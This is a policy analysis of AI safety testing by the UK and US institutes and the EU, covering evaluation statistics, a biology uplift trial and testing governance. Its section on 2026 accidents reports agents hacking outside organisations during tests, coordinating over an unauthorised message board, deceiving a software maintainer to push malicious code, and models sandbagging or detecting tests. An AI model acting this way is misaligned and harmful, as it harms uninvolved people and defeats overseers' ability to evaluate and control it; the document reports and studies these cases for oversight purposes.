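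This was an embarrassing failure for a body whose job is to test dangerous models safely. But it was also informative, because the agents went beyond their instructions in the real world. That is much closer to what people fear than a model showing in a self-replication test that it can copy itself if asked. By December UK AISI was running Zero Energy with the internet switched off.

### Whether these were "x-risk evals"

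None of these tests measures how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If "x-risk evals" means tests for abilities that might contribute to extinction, UK AISI's work on self-replication is the clearest example. By the time Kratsios spoke, the US institute had published only the Sonnet and o1 evaluations and the Llama exercise. Of these, only the work on AI development might meet a strict definition. Most of the rest concerned hacking, biology and ordinary skills.

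Kratsios may have used "x-risk" loosely, to include biological weapons and cyberattacks. His description of the work would then be more accurate, but the Action Plan he had just signed endorsed tests for those dangers.

He may also have known about evaluations that the public had not seen. Biden's memorandum had told the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own, and it might have done so without publishing the results. Its May 2026 announcement is only a small clue, because it describes the agreements as being for testing capabilities and risks related to national security, which could include almost anything.

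The American institute's published work changed after Trump took office, though it did not shift from existential risk to standards. The institute published evaluations of American models before it was renamed and of Chinese models afterwards, when it also began to cover censorship, cost and popularity. It tested hacking and software engineering throughout. In biology, its published tests went from measuring how well a model could do research to measuring whether it would answer sensitive questions. AI development no longer appeared as a separate subject.

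In Britain, neither the change of government in 2024 nor the institute's new name in 2025 produced a similar break. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* lists cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems as the subjects of its first published tests, from April 2024. The institute was still publishing results on cyber and autonomous systems more than a year after Labour came to power. Nearly all of its most prominent reports in 2026 were about hacking, but this may be because models improved at it so quickly, not because the institute decided to neglect the other dangers.

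## Whether the tests can measure catastrophic risk

Evaluators can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but a minister wants to know how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster, and nobody can work out that likelihood from the count alone.

### From a score to a risk

A capable model leads to harm only if several other things also go wrong, even when a criminal group wants to use it to shut down a water company.

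| Link in the chain | In the water company's case | Whether evaluators observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into such a network | Yes, in a simulation |
| Access | The group gets a model that will help | Partly, by testing safeguards |
| Intent | Some group wants to attack and tries | No; police and intelligence agencies have to estimate this |
| Remaining steps | The group picks a target, hides its tracks and works the pumps | Partly, in trials with people |
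| Defences | The company's staff fail to notice or stop the attack | Rarely |
| Damage | Thousands of homes lose water for days | No |

Some invented numbers show how much the other links matter. Suppose 20 groups a year try an attack like this with the model's help. They get into the network half the time, a fifth of those that get in manage the remaining steps, and the defenders fail to stop a tenth of those:

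20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 successful attacks a year

That is one attack every five years. Only the 0.5 in this estimate came from testing the model. If two groups a year try instead of 20, the estimate falls to one attack every fifty years. With 20 groups and defenders who fail half the time, it rises to one a year. An evaluator who measured the 0.5 perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the risk by a factor of fifty.

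Estimates of how much a model changes the risk are more reliable. If the groups would have broken in on only a tenth of their attempts without the model, the same calculation gives 0.04 attacks a year, so the model multiplies the risk by five. That factor doesn't depend on the number of groups or the skill of the defenders, provided the model doesn't change either. It might, because easier break-ins could attract more groups, and the water company could use the same model to find its own weaknesses first. Even so, a finding that a model makes one step much easier is more reliable than a verdict that the model is safe or dangerous.

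What evaluators can learn from access to a model depends on which version they test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, is misleading. They found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

Loss of control requires no human attacker, so the question is whether a model would try something harmful without being told to, which researchers call its propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, points out that a model's ability to complete a task is little guide to when it will attempt it. UK AISI's self-replication tests, for example, showed what models could do on request, but until the summer of 2026 there was much less evidence about what they would do unasked.

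### What ten attempts can show

Even the capability link is harder to measure than the published scores suggest. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack in April 2026, and gave a newer version ten more in May. The table shows the range of true success rates consistent with various results at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Result | True success rate |
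|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version, May) | About 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | Up to about 26% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder network) | At least about 78% |

The last two rows are one-sided, because a model cannot succeed less than never or more than always. For a model that fails ten times, the limit is the success rate *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

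(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 26%

The April and May ranges overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by this much by chance nearly one time in five.

A test in which the model never succeeds can be falsely reassuring. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. A criminal who made a hundred attempts would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the failures alerted somebody. To be reasonably sure that the true success rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row. Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost around $50,000, and they would take thousands of hours of computing time.

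Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by measuring how far the model gets, as UK AISI does. But more attempts on the same simulated company network reduce uncertainty only about how the model performs on that network. A real company may have different software and better staff, so the results may not apply to it.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Evaluators can study the remaining steps only by watching people attempt them. The largest experiment of this kind in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to complete five tasks that together resemble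 making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no human teachers, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The main outcome was whether people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

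People who had seen the models beat experts on written biology questions would probably have expected more. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can tell when a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question, whereas a novice often can't. The models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from video.

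The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance.

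The trial may also understate or overstate the danger in ways that more participants would not fix. A terrorist might be more determined than a paid student and better at questioning a model, and developers have replaced the mid-2025 models several times since. But a terrorist would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which the researchers supplied, and then carry out the whole process.

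### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

A much larger group of experts reached a similar conclusion about testing in general in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They also judge that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. UK AISI provides the report's secretariat, so these criticisms do not come from opponents of testing.

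Some of the faults they list make models look too capable. For example, a model may use a shortcut to find the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Other faults hide problems. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warm and found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests barely changed, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

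They also warn about saturated tests, on which so many models score near the top that the results no longer separate them. On the American institute's scale for model ability, for example, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 800 points above a task's difficulty will solve it about 99% of the time, and one 1,200 points above will solve it about 99.9% of the time. That 400-point gap in ability is large, almost as big as the one between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. But if each model attempts 20 tasks of that difficulty, both will probably get a perfect score.

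When a test is too easy for a model, the result shows only the minimum the model can do. UK AISI's hardest network was too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the institute needs a harder one to find out how good the model is at attacking networks of that kind. Building one takes time, and models may improve in the meantime.

Test awareness may be a more serious problem, because evaluators can't solve it by writing harder questions. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use. In experiments, some have also sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. A model that behaves well only when its input resembles a test would look safer than it is. Events in 2026 suggested that a model could also behave worse because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested.

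### The accidents of 2026

That summer, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations' computers during testing, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). Outsiders most closely examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

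Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators wondered whether such disclosures were a stunt to advertise the power of the companies' products. The investigators' access makes this unlikely in OpenAI's case. This explanation also doesn't fit the incident UK AISI reported in August, since the institute sells no models.

UK AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that people's vigilance had prevented damage that no technical barrier would have stopped.

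Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the assigned task, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. If the institute divided those evenly, each model had about nine runs, too few to rule out a rate of more than one in four. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

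The testers' own choices contributed to the agents' misbehavior. They gave the agents internet access, switched off some filters, and did not explicitly tell them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, faulty instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

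In August, UK AISI could not say how far the agents had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning often described the people it was targeting as simulated, and gave invalid grounds for this. Such reasoning does not show that the model is harmless, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

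In an experiment Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic restarted the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays are useful for comparing models' propensities under identical conditions. But they began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone in an ordinary session, or even in a hacking test.

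Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at detecting tests. If test awareness was the reason, the improvement might disappear in deployment.

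### What the accidents are evidence of

The accidents are evidence about propensity, since nobody asked the agents to attack outsiders. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have said that the idea of AI systems acting against people's wishes in the real world was speculative. Evaluators can now observe something close to loss of control and compare how often it happens in different models.

Whether the UK AISI incident was a full case of loss of control depends on the definition. The agents acted outside what their operators had authorised, and nobody noticed for up to three days. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as a system being outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for that. The UK AISI incident does not contradict their judgement, because the institute ended all the runs within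 an hour of the security team raising the alarm.

The incident also shows that testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The software maintainer had not agreed to take part and was at risk only because a government body was testing a model. UK AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. UK AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Evaluators will often have to choose between a safer test and a more realistic one, because real attackers use the internet and a model without access to it may do worse in a test than it would if a criminal were using it.

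None of this establishes that AI is likely to cause human extinction. An agent that one careful volunteer defeated is very far from a system that could overcome every defence people have and keep them from recovering. In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. This is a prediction about how quickly AI will overcome the remaining obstacles. The attack is a reason to take the prediction seriously, but it provides little information about the obstacles themselves.

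### Whether to measure less or act on imperfect tests

A sceptic can conclude from these problems that governments should test fewer models and agree on methods first. Kratsios held roughly this view in January 2026. Bengio and colleagues lend it some support by describing research on how to measure AI's capabilities and effects as immature and fragmented. So do Bowen and colleagues, who found that companies' methods lacked standardisation and that their published results were often too vague to guide policy. An official who receives a precise-looking score may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and would have been more careful without a score.

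Defenders reply that decisions about the terms of release cannot be put off, because companies release models every few months. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful policies, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. They note that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations for important release decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

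A sceptic might call the extra safeguards in that episode a response to a false alarm, since the laboratory trial used leading models from the same year and found no clear benefit to novices. A defender can answer that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and that adding safeguards was a small burden when the alternative was to guess. The defender's argument seems stronger, at least for minor precautions. The same evidence makes a much weaker case for keeping a useful model from the public for months.

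Taylor, who established the US institute, according to his biography, wants public, standardised testing tools built alongside the systems they are meant to check, and he rejects the choice between testing and standardising. He contrasts the hacking incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, whose proofs other people could verify. Nobody can verify a forecast of catastrophe in that way, but two laboratories can at least check whether they get the same score for the same model. UK AISI has been doing some of this work while continuing to test. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps in evaluation, according to Daws (2026) in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

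Repeating the biology trial with newer models and more people could shift the argument. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6% success rate. If models with far higher written scores still gave novices no measurable help, the sceptics would be right that those scores are a poor guide to danger. If the help grew along with the scores, governments could put more trust in the cheaper written tests.

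Researchers could also measure how often evaluators detect a danger that is present. A developer could train a harmless but forbidden behaviour into some copies of a model, then give several evaluators a mixture of altered and normal copies without telling them which was which. The results would favour the defenders if the detection rate was high, false alarms were few and laboratories agreed closely. A low detection rate would favour the sceptics, and would also show which methods to standardise.

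The accidents are mixed evidence on whether tests can measure catastrophic risk. UK AISI admitted that it had not anticipated behaviour so severe, which counts against its earlier tests as predictions, but the behaviour came to light because the institute was testing the models. METR wants independent investigators to determine after such incidents whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Warning signs in test results from before an accident would show evaluators what to look for next time, but if investigators repeatedly found none, it would be hard to defend using those tests to decide which models are safe to release.

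## Who should run the tests, and who should control the results

A test can influence a release only if the people who decide on it see the result and trust it. In the United States in 2026, most of those people worked in the White House. They took increasing control of the testing institute, but there is little sign that they gave its tests more attention.

### Four days in April, and a deleted web page

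In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the institute, then called CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Two years earlier, critics of Paul Christiano had likewise objected to his associations rather than to any test he had designed. Burns had a more ordinary conflict of interest, since he would have been testing the models of his former employer and its competitors. Agencies often handle such conflicts by keeping officials out of decisions about their former employers. Refusing to hire from the leading companies would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

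Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. The institute has had no permanent leader since, and the head of its "parent institute", evidently NIST, is also acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

That April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also invited Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute with him, according to a Commerce official cited by the news site The Information, whose report CNA relayed. If the account is right, Kratsios was helping to run the institute he had criticized over "x-risk evals".

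In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website, without explanation, the announcement of the institute's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times that the White House had ordered the deletion while it finished an executive order on frontier models. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, but it removed the clearest public statement of the institute's role when other officials were about to write a competing one.

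Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. So did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he told Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

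Warner had a point. In 2024 Biden had told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and Trump's order set up something similar. But "dismantled" is too strong a word for what happened to the institute, which kept testing throughout.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with testing. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out. He put three departments in charge: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the institute.

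The procedure has five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tasks that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. A model at or above it is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
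4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities and banks can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no minimum for the government's access and no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

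The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. It would provide little information about loss of control, because it measures what a model can do rather than what it would do unasked. The institute's own remit also included biological and chemical weapons.

It is less clear who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but the sentence before it is about setting the threshold, so the phrase could refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists read the order as giving the director both jobs, which is the natural reading because the order names nobody else to judge particular models. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models be released without a review, while one that is too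 low would delay harmless ones. Outside experts could not spot either mistake.

The NSA also has its own interest in the answer, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws is therefore useful to it as well as dangerous. There is no public evidence that this interest has affected a decision, but it is a reason to want a second opinion. The federation's proposal to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors would provide one, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the federation thinks the burden would be manageable because these centres already have secure buildings and Defense Department contracts.

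The choice of trusted partners has a similar problem. If a bank gets the strongest available model weeks before its rivals, it can repair its systems first and may also learn to use the model for ordinary business. The order contains no criteria for choosing between banks, and the federation wants NIST to publish some based on what an organisation does.

Finally, the order says that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing. This wording prevents officials from treating section 3 as a licensing law, but it does not affect any power the government has under other laws. The order also says that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials had ignored the promise about licensing.

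The Congressional Research Service also warned that a major developer might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find a danger. It noted that the order came with no new money, and that gathering sensitive details about the best American models in federal computer systems would give foreign spies a reason to attack those systems.

### The halt to publications and the suspension of Anthropic's models

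The Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in judging models. Other officials complained that it gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

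Despite the halt, the institute published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models or relaxed the rule for a few weeks. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the institute as no longer publishing its research.

Accounts of the institute's other work that summer also differ. Dean Ball had written that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's models. The Hindustan Times reported that they were still testing models and coordinating with other agencies, and two people familiar with the institute told Transformer much the same in July. The accounts may describe different weeks, but in all of them the institute had little influence.

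The clearest example came in June, when the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using export controls, which are rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners. It did not need section 3, so the clause against licensing did not stop it. Some reports said that Anthropic could not offer the models to foreign nationals, and others that the public lost access altogether. Both could be true if Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

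The institute, part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested one of the models only days before the suspension. Its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, who had already left his post as AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

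We know too little about the test results to say whether the decision was right. The officials might have had intelligence that justified the suspension, but if so, they did not publish it. The technical staff who could have explained the danger to the public had also been told not to publish.

### The secret framework of August

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished. It had met the deadline, and officials were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials would not disclose the document, the measures it used or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). They also refused to say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

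Five weeks later the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but he was speaking for a company whose model had just come through it. The public could not learn what the reviewers had found, or whether they had asked for any changes.

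The test questions need to stay secret, but most of the framework does not. Publishing how long a review takes, who makes the decision and whether a developer can challenge it would not help a hacker or a dishonest company. The Center for Democracy and Technology and a coalition of groups from the left and right have each asked the White House to release the framework.

Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around them instead of guessing whether its next model will need a review. Omitting open-source developers is also odd on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

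### Self-policing and the move towards the White House

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

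The institute's new name, CAISSI, followed Trump's order of the same day on the term "Super Intelligence". The institute remained part of NIST, and the change in whom its officials answered to mattered more than the new name.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The second report confirms a shift toward reporting to the White House, but not that the three officials had moved. The institute is formally part of a standards agency, but at least some of its leaders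 appear to answer to the president's staff.

Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the accord. They agreed that the companies would hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

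Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. Neither the accord nor the order answers his question. One sensible role would be to check the auditors by testing a sample of the same models and comparing the results. The institute would need to see the audits, and preferably it would publish how often it disagreed with them.

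### Six possible homes for testing

The table compares places where the United States could put its testers.

| Home | Expertise | Independence | Openness | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (NIST) | Strong on measurement, but few staff | Does not regulate or promote particular companies; the White House can remove the institute's director | Can publish its methods and results, when officials let it | None |
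| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Strong on hacking and foreign attackers | Independent of companies, but has its own uses for hacking tools | Very low | None under Order 14409 |
| White House | Few testers of its own | Most exposed to the president's political interests | Low in 2026 | Little of its own, but can direct agencies that have some |
| Energy Department | Nuclear secrets, national laboratories and supercomputers | Separate from the Commerce Department, but has a computing agreement with AI companies | Low for weapons work | None at present |
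| Separate agency | Would have to recruit staff or take them from elsewhere | Could be high if its leaders had fixed terms | Congress could require publication | Whatever Congress granted |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay salaries close to the companies' own | Usually depend on the companies for their fees | Depends on the contract or the law | None, though a law could make companies hire them |

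Different dangers call for different experts, so expertise alone does not determine who should run the tests. The NSA is a sensible place to test hacking but not biology. Somebody still has to make the tests comparable and notice dangers that no agency is responsible for, and a measurement agency is well suited to both tasks. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided the work in roughly this way and had the other agencies share their results with the institute. Trump replaced that memorandum three days after signing his own order, and the new memorandum's section on AI threats names security officials but not the institute.

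NIST's place in the Commerce Department may be a problem, because the department exists to promote economic growth and a tester may have to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Some members of Congress have therefore talked about moving the institute to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer. This would replace one conflict of interest with another. The War Department, for example, wants to use the most capable models and would have a reason to favour a supplier it depended on.

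The strongest argument for moving the institute to the White House is that decision-makers might listen to its testers there. In June the institute tested a model, and the people making the decision apparently took little notice. An official who works near Wiles is harder to ignore than one in a small office at NIST. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the institute more prominence, and perhaps more money.

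Biden's memorandum already required the institute to report to the president at least once a year, but that was a written duty with a stated subject. An informal arrangement leaves less of a record, so it would be harder to discover later that someone had asked the institute to soften a conclusion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, fears that handling safety as a matter of executive secrecy will also push consumer protection, privacy and civil rights out of view.

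Congress could reduce much of the danger without moving the institute by requiring it to send its findings to the relevant committees on the same day as to the White House, with a classified annex where necessary. The president's staff would get the findings just as quickly but could not quietly suppress them.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Jay Obernolte's bill to write the institute into law, H.R. 9363, is the most modest of three proposals. It would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That moved the bill closer to a vote by the full House, and in late July Obernolte was still working on the funding amount.

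He had offered, then withdrawn, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported him, according to FedScoop. Under a House rule, the bill could not exceed the $20 million ceiling that the Appropriations Committee had set. This is less than the $27 million that the administration had requested for 2027. An authorisation is also only permission to spend, and Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

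Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that under the bill the institute could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A permanent legal basis would make the institute harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But it would not necessarily have changed the events of 2026, because a president can usually replace the head of an office created by Congress, and can keep its reports unpublished, unless the law says otherwise. To prevent this, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term or require publication. The bill does call for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST and give it more powers.

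The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million a year and move the institute out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The institute would license private organisations to audit models, and frontier developers would have to use one of them. The licences would cover auditors rather than AI models, and developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

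This arrangement would leave the government with a small but important job. Auditors have a reason to be lenient because companies choose and pay them, but the risk of losing their licences discourages it. That threat works only if the institute can recognise a bad audit, so it would have to keep testing models itself. The draft had not been introduced by July. Its provisions overriding many state AI laws had alienated most Democrats, and its authors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

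The third proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Developers would be barred from deploying such a model without taking part in the testing programme, and violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. They would have to submit to the test but would not have to pass it, so this too falls short of a licence. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

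Of the three, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give government testers a legal right to examine a model. By the summer of 2026 it had not become law, and nobody in the government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to the institute. The bill also comes closest to what critics of an "FDA for AI" fear, because a department that can block a model's deployment until the company cooperates can cause long delays. A deadline for finishing each test would address much of this concern.

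### Britain's influence and Europe's legal power

UK AISI shows how far a tester can get without legal power. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding of the American institute and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press reports eight times the funding, because it counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the American institute, while Transformer counts about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

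The money seems to have produced results that developers use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none from the American institute, which may have reported its findings privately. UK AISI can only get a developer's next model if the developer hands it over, and a developer that expects useful advice has a reason to do so.

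UK AISI also has close ties to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Yet it continues to publish, including an August 2026 account of its own agents attacking outsiders. A testing body can evidently work closely with a head of government and intelligence officials and still publish. The American institute stopped publishing because officials told it to. British ministers could presumably give UK AISI the same order, because no law protects its independence either.

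The European Union has done nearly the opposite by starting with legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

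The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so even this is not a licensing system in the usual sense.

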